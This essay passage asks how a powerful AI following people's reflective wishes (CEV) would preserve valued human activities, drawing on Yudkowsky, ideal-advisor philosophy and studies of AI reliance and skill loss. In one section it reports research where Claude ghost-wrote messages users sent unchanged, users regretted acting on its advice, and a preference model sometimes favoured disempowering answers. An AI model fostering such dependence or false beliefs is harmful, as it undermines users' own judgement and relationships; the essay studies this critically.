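If she wanted to know whether the theorem is true, she has gained once somebody has checked the proof. If she wanted to understand why it's true, she may also have gained, although a correct proof can be hard to learn from. She can still look for her own proof if she avoids reading the model's, but she now knows that one exists. She can no longer be the first to prove the theorem, or help the colleagues who were waiting for the result, since they already have it.

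A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare discusses a similar case from an earlier essay by Wolf, in which other researchers announce a breakthrough weeks before a scientist reaches her own result. Her work was as good as it would have been without their announcement, and she may have enjoyed it just as much, but it no longer makes the contribution it was supposed to make.

Lederman's story about the alien only partly applies to the mathematician. The alien kept penicillin to itself, so Fleming still made an enormous difference to human beings, whereas the mathematician's rival has published. The story gives her a reason to care less about being first, but not about having nothing to add.

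Some mathematical work has disappeared without much mourning. William Shanks calculated π to 707 decimal places by hand in 1873, with a mistake at the 527th, and later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers. By the 1940s a machine could have produced the table in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. Mathematicians moved on to other problems, which were left to them only because machines couldn't yet solve them.

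Lederman reports that the Fields medallist Terence Tao expected AI to be a copilot for working mathematicians within two years, and imagined it one day proving thousands of theorems at once. Another Fields medallist, Akshay Venkatesh, has written that mechanising this kind of thinking will change what we understand mathematics to be. Lederman thinks he is suggesting that mathematics might come to be about human understanding, or the artistry of proof, rather than getting the answers.

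That would preserve a good deal. A person can understand a theorem for the first time even if a million others already do. Checking and explaining the machines' proofs could also keep mathematicians busy, and other people would really need that work until machines did it better. But Lederman isn't consoled, because he was trained to produce knowledge and not just to acquire it. On Wolf's account, if finding a proof that everybody already has is only a puzzle, it may also be no more meaningful than a crossword. She would have to be persuaded that mathematics is worth engaging with whether or not the answer is new, which seems right, since she says much the same about philosophy and basketball.

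People often cite chess as an encouraging example. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, but Lederman notes that the game has never been more popular. Polak replied that computers have made the world championship more technical and less interesting, and that people have turned to a version with shuffled starting positions to escape this. He also thought that people watch a high jumper to see a human jump, but want a work of art for the finished product. If theorems are like works of art in this way, few people outside mathematics will take much interest in somebody who proves an old theorem beautifully.

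### Needs that people keep on purpose

An AI could avoid the mathematician's problem by not telling her the answer. Bostrom suggested in the interview with Bi that people with very long lives might save some unsolved mysteries, as one saves a rare bottle of champagne. Udell objects in *David Udell's Shortform* that this would defeat the purpose, because a discovery isn't pioneering if the AI had to take care not to spoil it, and helping people isn't practical benevolence if you had to ask for the danger to stay.

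If an AI left a disease uncured so that doctors had work, the doctors who treated it would make an obvious difference to their patients. But the AI would be keeping those patients ill for the doctors' benefit. That would be wrong because the patients' need for treatment is real, and no decent doctor who found out would want it to continue.

A football team, by contrast, needs a goalkeeper only because the players have agreed to rules that make one necessary. They could replace her with a machine that never lets in a goal, but they wouldn't want to, because they want a match with people in it. If she stays at home, her friends miss that match, and their disappointment is real even though their need for her depends on an artificial obstacle.

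The dialects of Val Camonica also need people. A machine could store every word for chestnuts and speak each village's version, but that wouldn't make it a language the villagers speak with each other. Lederman's wife was in a primary school class of only four children, and in a group that small each speaker makes a large difference. But the young people have mostly stopped using the dialect, and nobody wants to force them to stay. A grandfather who discouraged his granddaughter from leaving so that he would have someone to talk to would be treating her a little like the patient with the uncured disease.

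One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the people who have the need would be glad to lose it. The patients would, while the footballers and the remaining dialect speakers wouldn't, because meeting the need together is a large part of what they want. Bostrom's Person A is harder to place because she'd presumably prefer not to be sad, but she agreed to it for somebody else's sake. Her sadness is real and B can relieve it, but he may feel foolish once he remembers why she arranged it.

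By this test, an unproved theorem could belong on either side. If mathematicians ask an AI not to reveal the proof and nobody else minds, they have set themselves a game, and Udell is right that the winner won't have made a pioneering discovery in the old sense. If engineers need the theorem to make a bridge safe, withholding the proof is like leaving the disease uncured. Udell allows that such a world could have plenty of meaning if making a practical difference to your own small part of its culture is enough. The goalkeeper and the dialect speaker already make that kind of difference.

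### What people would still want if they knew

Some people's wish to be needed depends on a false belief. An office manager may work through her holidays because she thinks the office would collapse without her. If she found out that it runs well without her, she might go to the beach. A father who believes that only he can get the baby to sleep may be relieved to learn that anyone can, or he may notice that he wants to hold her anyway. An AI could predict which of them would carry on after learning the truth, as it could for the woman who bakes bread because she thinks shop bread makes her ill.

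The nurse's case is more painful because she wants her patients to recover and also wants to be the one who helps them, and these wishes normally go together. If a machine can do her work better, learning the facts leaves her with both wishes but puts them in conflict. Most nurses, one hopes, would put the patients first and still be sorry. An AI would misunderstand her if it gave her sorrow no weight, and much more seriously if it let patients suffer to spare her feelings.

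Wanting to matter to a particular person doesn't depend on being better than a machine, so learning what machines can do needn't weaken that desire. The desire can still involve a mistake about what the other person wants. A grandmother may cook an enormous lunch every Sunday for grandchildren who would rather sit and talk to her. If she knew this, she might stop cooking the lunch but still have them over every Sunday.

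The general wish to be of use to somebody may owe a lot to upbringing. Lederman says his parents thought people's purpose was to meet real needs, and he suspects that people who grow up without necessary work won't miss it. That doesn't make his own wish a mistake. He knows the arguments against his grief, accepts most of them, and expects to go on grieving, so learning more facts probably wouldn't change what he wants. His grandchildren may want something else, and an AI that followed each person's reflective wishes would have no reason to keep work necessary for them just because he wants it.

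## What an AI following this standard would do and leave undone

The members of a village choir would like it to continue. A very capable AI could help by leaving the singing to them. It could also protect what the choir depends on, such as a dry hall and free evenings. Or it could encourage people to join, perhaps by praising choirs whenever somebody asked how to spend an evening.

An AI that acts only where people's reflective wishes agree could preserve a choir by leaving it alone, protecting its hall or encouraging people to sing, but these need different amounts of agreement. Leaving the choir alone needs none. Protecting the hall needs some, because it may mean stopping somebody, such as a developer who wants to build flats there. Forbidding building near any choir in the world needs more. Encouraging people to sing needs the most, since Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be much slower to bring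 something about than to prevent it.

According to the argument that an AI following people's reflective wishes would preserve the activities they love, the AI must leave those activities alone and protect them, but it need not encourage them. That is enough for knitting, which needs only wool and time. A choir needs other people who want to sing, and if they all lose interest, the AI can't save it by maintaining the hall. The AI could do more if people were staying at home only because each thought nobody else would come. Telling them that the others also want to sing would hardly count as steering them, because they would all be glad to know.

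### Emergency first aid

Yudkowsky asked whether people would want a CEV to aim for the best possible outcome or to *satisfice*, which means to aim for one that is good enough. He guessed they would want it to satisfice. In that case, the AI would deal with civilisation's emergencies, and people would do the rest of their work and decide their own future.

This guess fits his view of what the AI can predict. When it extrapolates the wishes of billions of people, it gets a range of possible answers, and a satisficing AI would look for something acceptable across the range. Suppose it can't tell whether people would, on reflection, turn out to be fond of leisure, fairly indifferent, or keen to do things themselves. It scores two plans from 0 to 10 for each possibility, in that order, and counts 5 as good enough:

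doing all the work: 10, 10, 1 (average 7)

first aid only: 7, 7, 6 (average 6.7)

An AI aiming for the highest average result would do all the work, while one aiming for a good enough result in every case would give only first aid. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI could have a reason to hold back even if it thought people would probably like having everything done for them.

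First aid also requires less detailed predictions. Yudkowsky guessed that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's wishes are to converge on meeting it. People are far more likely to agree on stopping an epidemic than on how to spend a Sunday. He warned against standing in awe of a plan chosen this way, because it might not match the best decision of any actual person.

"First aid" could include enormous changes. Yudkowsky strongly disliked ageing, for example, and ending it would transform careers, families and probably shared activities such as choirs. The size of a change therefore doesn't settle whether it is first aid or humanity's own work. It matters more whether people would simply be glad to be rid of the problem.

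A reader, Samantha Atkins, objected that even this would be an alien "gift", when humanity ought to grow capable of solving its own problems. Yudkowsky replied that a CEV would give people a breathing space in which to grow up. He also said that humans would have built and paid for it to fix things, so he would call it humanity solving its own problems, if only at a very abstract level. This second argument is reasonable for an epidemic, because patients rarely mind who ends it. It doesn't work for mountain climbing, because a climber wants to reach the summit by her own effort, and being carried there by a machine wouldn't satisfy her even if people she knew had helped to program it.

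Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to leave philosophy to people. He thought a CEV that argued with them, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt them, because they would start asking it for answers instead of working out their own. So if a woman wondered whether she would still want to cook after fifty years of reflection, the AI might have a good idea of the answer but wouldn't tell her.

### A few rules that everyone can learn

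Yudkowsky pictured a CEV choosing *background rules* rather than managing the details of each person's life. By rules he meant regularities that seem like part of nature, not legal regulations. One such rule today is that people get older, weaker and sicker, and then die. People would be able to understand, predict and use the new rules, and there would be few enough to learn in a reasonable time.

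If a rule made every fall survivable, a climber could still slip, lose a day's progress and go home without reaching the top. She would know beforehand what the rule did, and it would do the same for everyone, so nothing would be watching her and deciding whether she deserved help. She would also know that climbing had become less dangerous, and some climbers would mind that.

Yudkowsky kept these rules out of the initial dynamic, the procedure programmers would write. He thought they would be complicated to program, and because they were guesses, each would add a chance of error. They were also only a means to an end, and would matter only if people wanted to live under their own CEV. A decent initial dynamic should be able to work out such rules for itself, and it would be harder to remove a rule later than to add one. Finally, he thought the rules were too much fun to speculate about.

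Yudkowsky warned readers against arguing about what a CEV would choose, which he expected to be enjoyable, useless and distracting, and he tried not to get caught up in his own picture of the future. Anyone who says what a CEV would do about choral singing or climbing is therefore guessing. Yudkowsky's own guesses have no special authority, since he designed the procedure so that its programmers would not have to supply the answer.

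### Help that doesn't adapt to you

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* gives a fuller case for background rules, beginning with courts. Judges often follow earlier decisions even when they could now think of better ones. The usual justification is that people can make contracts and plans only if they know what the courts will do. A judge who aimed for the best result in each case would make planning harder for everybody else.

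A powerful helper could cause a similar problem. Yudkowsky describes an AI that tops up your earnings to a million dollars, so working makes no difference to your total. That AI satisfices, since its goal is only that you have at least a million, so satisficing alone doesn't leave people in charge of their lives. An AI that individually adjusted each person's life to be just good enough could cancel the effect of most of what they did. A rule that didn't adapt to individuals would preserve more of that effect.

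A rescuer can also change how people act without rescuing anyone. A climber who knows that a helicopter will rescue her from any trouble may set off in bad weather without a map. Like the children with trust funds, she has less reason to rely on herself, and she may never learn to judge the weather.

The AI could try to avoid this by announcing that no rescue would come, then intervening anyway if things got bad enough. Yudkowsky remarked that this hadn't worked too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank. Investors who expect a rescue tend to take bigger risks, even if the chairman tells them there won't be one.

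A superintelligence might be a better liar. He objects that someone may want to actually steer her own life, not just believe she does, in the same way that she may want a lover who is a person and not a convincing puppet. If so, a secret rescuer has failed to give her what she wants, even if she never finds out. The objection doesn't apply to somebody who cares only about how her life feels. It also leaves everyone else with a hard choice, because people become careless if they know they will be rescued, and hiding the rescue deceives them.

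He considered changing people so that they wouldn't relax when they expected help. But he preferred to look first for ways to change their surroundings, because changing people raises harder issues and might have to be done slowly.

He suggested giving people a world with improved background rules, as stable and understandable as gravity, "but free of meddling gods beyond that". He thought people would pray to anything that resembled a god, since they pray even when there isn't one. But they don't pray to gravity to ignore their aeroplanes. They know it makes no exceptions, so they learn how it works and use it. He offered his proposal as a minimum that any other solution should equal or beat, and said he had yet to think of a less poisonous kind of help.

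Readers questioned whether good rules could be that simple. "No fall is ever fatal" is quick to learn, but enforcing it takes intelligence, because something has to recognise a fall and tell a climber from her rucksack. One reader feared that people would end up living under an alien mind, and thought it might be better for that mind to seem like a person, because people are good at reasoning about people. Yudkowsky replied that a rule has to be simple for humans to predict, even if it is complicated in itself. People can predict a judge by thinking as the judge does, although the judge's thinking is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism. He added that a world with smarter-than-human gods in it would be less predictable even in this sense.

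Another reader asked whether the AI would still determine what happened. If it could foresee everything that would follow from each set of rules, it would be choosing the results when it chose the rules. An AI that gives you a fixed sum because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750 raises the same problem. The rules would leave people freer if the AI picked them for being fair and easy to use, without working out what each person would do under them, though it's unclear whether a mind that powerful could avoid knowing.

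### Shortcuts that nobody takes

Stable rules would still let people ask the AI for things. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an offer can do harm even if nobody accepts it. He imagined a computer game with a long, difficult route to the end of each level. A corridor beside it avoids all the enemies and gives the player everything she would have earned by fighting them. The player never uses the corridor but can always see it, and Yudkowsky thought this would make the game less fun.

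Yudkowsky pointed to research suggesting that an extra option can hurt people even when they are free to ignore it. If you choose one dessert from a menu of fourteen, you give up thirteen others, and people tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain. He also recalled an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate one or were never offered one. This evidence is shakier than the game. A reader later linked to research that found no significant effect from offering people more choices.

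Other readers recognised the corridor from games they knew. One played Skyrim, a fantasy game that lets players change the difficulty at any time. He found the harder settings more satisfying overall, but was tempted to lower the difficulty after every hard battle. Another mentioned Deus Ex: Human Revolution, in which players can get past almost every obstacle by crawling through the vents. He thought this undermined an otherwise well-designed game.

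But the Skyrim player kept playing on the harder settings, and people still walk up Snowdon in Wales although a railway runs nearly to the top. A visible shortcut seems to take away some of the pleasure, usually without destroying it. The closeness of the shortcut probably matters too, since a railway on the other side of the mountain is easier to forget than repeated offers of a lift along the path.

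An AI that will do anything on request could give people an easy way to skip the effort in every activity. It could at least stay quiet until somebody spoke to it. It could also let people arrange in advance to be refused help, so that a climber might tell it on Friday not to give her a lift before Sunday unless she was in danger. That would help her resist temptation, but she would still know that the person on the next ridge could have a lift. The AI could prevent this only by refusing that person too, which may wrong them if they want the help.

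### An illness, a mountain and a proof

Suppose that Ruth, a mathematician, has a kidney disease. She hopes to climb a mountain in August, and she has spent years on a theorem. A helper that knew only her goals would cure her, put her on the summit and hand her the proof. One that also knew which activities she valued would treat the three differently:

| | What she wants as a result | What she wants as an activity | What the AI does |
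|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | To be well | Nothing | Offers her the cure |
| Mountain | To reach the top and come home alive | To climb it by her own skill and judgement | Prevents a fatal fall and leaves the rest to her |
| Proof | To know whether the theorem is true, and why | To find the proof herself | Says nothing about it until she asks |

Ruth wants her kidney disease gone, but she may want to get her strength back by training on the hills instead of waking up fit. If so, the AI would cure the disease but not restore her fitness.

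The proof is harder to handle because other people can ask for it. If a colleague requests it and publishes it the next day, the AI will have done Ruth little good by not telling her. Mathematicians might agree to have AIs withhold the answers to some problems for a few years, except from anyone who needed them, but a colleague who was merely curious would lose something.

Now suppose that Ruth's doctor has been looking for a cure himself. He thinks he is two years away from it, and he would love to get there. The AI already has one. If the disease kills twenty people a day, waiting for him would cost

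20 × 365 × 2 = 14,600 lives.

The AI shouldn't wait. The patients' wish to live is strong and clear, and the doctor would probably be horrified, once he thought about it, that anyone had died for his research. If patients could take the drug safely without anyone knowing exactly how it worked, the AI could provide it so that nobody died waiting, and leave the explanation for him to find. That would be a smaller discovery than he had hoped to make.

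Most struggles burden other people much less. A father who insists on making pancakes from scratch keeps his children waiting for breakfast. They may grumble and still not want a machine to make them, in which case the AI can let him cook unless the children are going hungry. Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing one person's enjoyment against another's inconvenience, but it helps to ask whether the people inconvenienced would accept it on reflection.

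An AI could also reduce the risk that climbers impose on others. When a climber gets into trouble today, volunteers may have to risk their lives to rescue her, which gives them a good reason to object to reckless climbing. If machines did the rescuing, she could take greater risks without endangering anyone else. The volunteers might miss the work, but they could hardly expect climbers to get into trouble just to provide it.

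### Reliance a person would endorse on reflection

Nobody has built an AI that follows CEV, but Anthropic uses a much smaller version of the idea for its Claude AI assistants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training them. Under this document, Claude should not encourage people to rely on it if that isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable forms of reliance are "those that a person would endorse on reflection".

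In the document's example, someone asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. Claude can simply provide the code, unless the person has said they want to improve their own abilities or Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

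This is like the treasure hunt, where handing Fred the diamond would spoil his afternoon. But Askell and colleagues ask for much less extrapolation than CEV does. Claude considers one person at a time and shouldn't assume too much about what they "really" want. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to Fred's human friends.

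The test is hard to apply from inside a conversation. A student and a busy shopkeeper may ask for the same code, but only the student would later wish she had written it herself. Anthropic also acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document intends, so finding out what happens in practice requires looking at the conversations.

### Messages people wished they hadn't sent

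In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked when they wrote the paper. The team looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They called these outcomes *disempowerment*. They mostly measured the potential for it, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next.

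To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. One model filtered out those that were plainly irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

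In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over fifty to a hundred exchanges or more. It supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users accepted the messages with little or no change and came back for more. A man who does this may get his date, but the woman he is writing to presumably thinks the messages come from him. He also gets no practice talking to her, which he will need when they meet.

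In 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500, the researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values on Claude's advice and regretted it. Many had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers could count only people who expressed regret in the same conversation.

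Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. For the people who later wished they had trusted their own judgement, immediate approval would have been a poor guide to what they wanted on reflection. But the ratings and the regrets counted above come from different sets of conversations, so we can't tell whether the same people who approved at the time later had regrets.

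People's later judgement can also mislead. In 0.048% of conversations, people had apparently adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret, so an AI that waited for complaints would conclude that it had served them well. Under CEV's "knew more" clause, the AI would instead consider what these people would think if they learned that there was no conspiracy.

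The high ratings also matter for how companies build AI systems, because developers often train a system partly on which answers people prefer, and people usually state that preference immediately. The researchers found that a program trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering one. They also acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer to someone else. If some people would keep that desire after reflection, an AI that followed their wishes would have to let them defer.

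In this study, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. The researchers' example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That seems right for most drivers, but a sailor who loves navigating by the stars can't do what she values without the skill.

### Getting the code without learning to write it

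If an activity takes skill, protecting it includes protecting people's chance to learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on software developers learning Trio, a library for writing Python programs that handle several tasks at once. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, describes the participants as 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them already knew Trio. After a warm-up, they used it to build two features and then took a quiz.

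Half had an AI assistant, and the others had only web search and documentation. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, according to the software newsletter Engineer's Codex, a model that is now well behind the best. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Their median time was about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing mistakes), a skill people need to check an AI's code.

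The people in the AI group who learned more had asked the assistant follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked about concepts while writing the code themselves. But they chose to use it that way, so they may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The experiment shows that giving people the assistant reduced what they learned on average, but not how much better they would have done if somebody had told them to ask for explanations.

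The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who get worse after they stop practising from novices who never become good. A retired violinist who lets a machine play for her can remember playing and decide whether she misses it, but a child who has always had the machine can't.

The same problem turns up outside software jobs. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option to ask for simulated AI help, and then alone again. People used help more when it was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Some may have asked because they were already finding the puzzles harder, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

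In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. The site enforces no limit on AI help, so two people can submit equally good programs even if only one of them has learned to write one. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two major contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results fit the idea that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude people who use it instead of practice. An AI that judged its help by the quality of the finished program could not tell these two groups apart.

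These studies don't establish that AI is eroding people's skills in general. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments can measure what people learn but are too small to cover everyday use, while records of everyday use don't measure learning. In the experiments it discusses, people's ability to work without help often stayed the same or fell, and the result depended a good deal on how they used the AI.

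A lower quiz score is also no loss to somebody who never wanted to learn Trio. A shopkeeper who needs a working website may be happy to forget how it works. But a junior engineer who has always had her debugging done for her doesn't know whether she would have come to enjoy it. If she says she doesn't miss it, an AI trying to work out her reflective wishes has to decide how much weight to give that answer, since she might have answered differently after a year of doing her own debugging.

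## Whether one person's reflective wishes are well defined

The junior engineer who doesn't miss debugging might say the opposite after a year of doing it herself. If one of these answers rests on a mistake, as Fred's choice of box A did, an AI following her reflective wishes can correct it. But possibly neither does, and then there might be no single answer to what she would want on reflection. This problem would arise even if the AI had to follow only her wishes.

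### Ideal advisors

Philosophers debated a similar problem before anyone applied it to AI. An *ideal-advisor theory* holds that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would want for their actual self. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) compares such theories with CEV and traces the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Richard Brandt's 1979 version tests whether a desire survives when the person is vividly and repeatedly confronted with the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with what that person would "want himself to want" if he had full information about his situation and reasoned without error.

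Someone who wants to see a film this evening should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her already knows, so she has no wish to look it up, but she would want her uninformed self to. Railton's wording handles this case because it refers to what the informed version would want for the uninformed one. Fred's treasure hunt needed the same adjustment.

Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind these theories: a person's good must be linked to what motivates her, and what would motivate her with full information is a better guide to her good than what motivates her now. These intuitions are hard to satisfy together, because the more information you give someone, the less she may resemble the person you were trying to help.

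Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that CEV's task is easier than the one these theories address. A philosopher who says what it *is* for something to be good for a person needs a plausible answer in every case. An AI only has to find out what the person values, and a roughly right answer may be enough.

Approximating a person's reflective wishes helps if there is something definite to approximate. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky compared the problem to chess. Nobody can compute perfect play, but programmers can approximate it because they can say exactly what counts as winning. If they could only tell the program to make "good moves", they would have nothing to approximate. Fred's case has something like a definition of winning, since he wants the diamond, but the engineer's case may not.

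### The same facts, told differently

David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can be presented in many ways. What a person wants after learning them may depend on how they were presented to her.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to learn the violin. You could tell him that an hour a day for ten years comes to about 3,650 hours, play him a recording of what his first month would sound like, or describe an evening nine years from now when he plays a quartet with three friends. Even if all of this is true and you tell him everything, you still have to decide how long to spend on the first month's screeching and how long on the quartet. Brandt's requirement that the information be vivid doesn't settle that, since you can present both vividly.

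An AI could model many reasonable presentations and check whether the man reached the same view each time. If he did, Velleman's objection would not show that his reflective wishes are poorly defined.

### Mastery first or ease first

The order in which someone learns things may also matter. Suppose Marta has inherited a small sailing boat, and an AI could do any share of the sailing for her. She has no settled view about how much help she wants. On a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the AI does everything), she starts at 50. She then hears two accounts in turn, one about the pleasures of having mastered sailing and the other about the pleasures of lying on deck while the AI sails.

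Suppose that an account moves her 20 points if she is undecided or already leaning that way. If she is leaning the other way, she listens more sceptically and moves only 5. After she has heard each account three times, her views have gone like this:

mastery first: 50 → 30 → 35 → 15 → 20 → 0 → 5

ease first: 50 → 70 → 65 → 85 → 80 → 100 → 95

If she keeps listening, she stays between 0 and 5 in the first case and between 95 and 100 in the second. Both views are stable, though she has heard the same things equally often in both cases. The numbers are invented, but any rule that makes people more receptive to what they already believe could have a similar effect.

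One could reply that Marta is biased and that an AI could correct for this, since she would return to 50 in either order if she gave both accounts a fair hearing and moved 20 points each time. But this reply works less well if she learns by experience. If she learns to sail first, she will notice every badly set sail when she later tries lying on deck, whereas if she first spends a summer being carried about perfectly, she will find her own first attempts at sailing slow and clumsy. She isn't misjudging what she sees in either case, but her experience has given her different abilities and tastes in each.

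An AI could also influence the order without meaning to. If it began by sailing the boat because Marta hadn't said she minded, she would get the lesson in ease first. When it later found that she liked being sailed around, it would have partly caused that preference.

Arbital describes a partial safeguard. If a pill made you think murder was right, murder would still be wrong, because what you mean by "right" depends on the mind you have now. Likewise, an AI that trained Marta to be lazy and then indulged her wouldn't have followed her wishes. However, the safeguard works best when her present mind already contains an answer, and Marta started out undecided.

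In Yudkowsky's terms, her volition has a lot of spread, so the AI should be slow to act on either result. It could still act on a wish that appears in both, such as her wish for a boat that doesn't sink.

### Lives that people have to live to judge

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that basing a person's good on fully informed preferences is unworkable. As Muehlhauser and Williamson explain, he thought you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. Sobel gave the example of first kisses. Once you have kissed several people, you can't find out what kissing someone else would have been like as your first kiss. An advisor who has been an expert sailor would have the same trouble experiencing a beginner's excitement on a first trip.

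Sobel thought the most plausible way around this problem was for the advisor to live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all her memories back at the end. He doubted it would work. Suddenly remembering a life lived with a very different outlook may be so unlike living it that she would misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad, and an advisor tough enough to survive it might be too unlike you to speak for you.

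Sobel also had a simpler worry, that because people's outlooks change, the fully informed version of a woman at twenty may disagree with the fully informed version of her at sixty. It looks arbitrary to listen to only one of them, but combining their views means deciding how much each preference counts.

The philosopher Rosati (1995), who gave ideal-advisor theories their name, doubts that a single advisor could compare very different lives. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains why by contrasting such a choice with one between ice cream flavors. Choosing between licorice and peach doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness" determines what you will be able to feel. Someone able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to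 base a preference. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. A skilled life and an easy one also differ less than Rosati's pair, since many people enjoy both their work and their holidays.

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they adapt from Bostrom. The AI models many versions of you, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and some of them vote and trade with one another. No version has to live several lives and forget them, and voting lets the AI combine their views. In Marta's case, the members who love mastery might care most about the difficult passages, and those who love ease about being spared the dull ones. They could agree that the AI should steer only when nothing much is happening.

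Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament has its own problems. No member has lived every life, so each may overrate or underrate parts of her own life. If most of the lives you could lead would drive you insane, choosing members at random would give you "a vote by the mad". For Marta, the result might depend on how many members came from lives with plenty of help, and the AI would need a reason for choosing that proportion. A reader of the paper asked why a parliament should settle disagreements within one person when people don't accept it as a final answer to disagreements between people.

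Yudkowsky questioned whether living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he wrote, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather it asked how he judges the future experience by his present values. For Marta, this means asking whether a summer on deck would teach her something about ease or just get her used to it. But practising an activity also makes people fonder of it, so an AI that disregarded every liking produced by experience would disregard her love of sailing too.

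### A year that takes the advisor a second

Sobel also feared that an advisor used to something close to perfection would judge your life so limited that you would be better off dead. The advisor might be comparing your life with her own, as someone might compare life after severe brain damage with life before it. Even if accurate, that comparison could be a poor measure of whether your life is worth living.

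A milder form of the same problem arises for activities we value partly for the effort they take. Suppose you have spent a year learning to make a good chair. An advisor who knows all about wood and thinks enormously faster than you do could have designed the chair in a second. She may regard your year much as you would regard a year spent adding up one column of figures, and advise the AI to give you a chair.

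Yudkowsky suspected that the advisor's gloom comes from a human habit of judging things as gains or losses from wherever one happens to be, with losses counting about twice as much. Suppose her life is worth 100 and yours is worth 40. If she imagines moving from her life to yours, she sees a loss of 60, which feels to her like a loss of 120:

her imagined loss: 2 × (100 − 40) = 120

Your life is still worth 40, and the extra loss comes from where the advisor started. Yudkowsky thought an AI would have to remove this habit of judging from a starting point anyway, because it makes people's preferences inconsistent. The advisor would also have an accurate model of you, so she would know how much a small improvement would please you. This is a good answer to the idea that you would be better off dead, but a weaker one about the chair, because she could know exactly how pleased you would be and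 still think you were pleased about something trivial.

Another reader thought that an advisor so far above you should recommend raising you to her level. That would not help the chair-maker, who would then find chairs trivial too. A reader of Arbital proposed giving the advisor only the knowledge and skills that you could acquire with enough time and resources. She would then see you as uninformed rather than hopeless. An advisor who had learned woodwork slowly would also understand what the year was like. But with enough time you could learn almost anything, so the proposal needs a limit, such as an ordinary human lifetime.

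Railton may seem to have already solved the problem, because the advisor only has to say what she wants for you. She can want you to spend a year making chairs without wanting that for herself. Likewise, a chess grandmaster who sees a checkmate at once can want a six-year-old to find it alone.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because the advisor still needs a standard for deciding what is good for you. If she uses your standard, she can tell you that the wood is rotten but not that you wasted the year you spent making a chair. If she uses her own, the value of that year depends on what matters to someone who finds chairs easy to make. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, making a chair may matter to you partly because your hands are clumsy and your time is short.

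When an AI asks the advisor about effort, it could therefore give her more facts without making her much faster or cleverer. However, CEV's clause about thinking faster favors speeding her up. If the AI did change her that much, Yudkowsky's caution about distant extrapolations would at least make it slow to act on what she said.

### Whether her verdict should matter to you

Even if an advisor reaches a clear verdict, you may not care about it. Rosati argues that what is good for you has to connect with what you care about. Norlin explains that an advisor must be able to sympathise with your friends to understand how they feel when you freely point out their faults. If you can't sympathise with them, you may not care that she wants you to stop. Norlin compares this with a chocolate-hater, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself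 wants her to.

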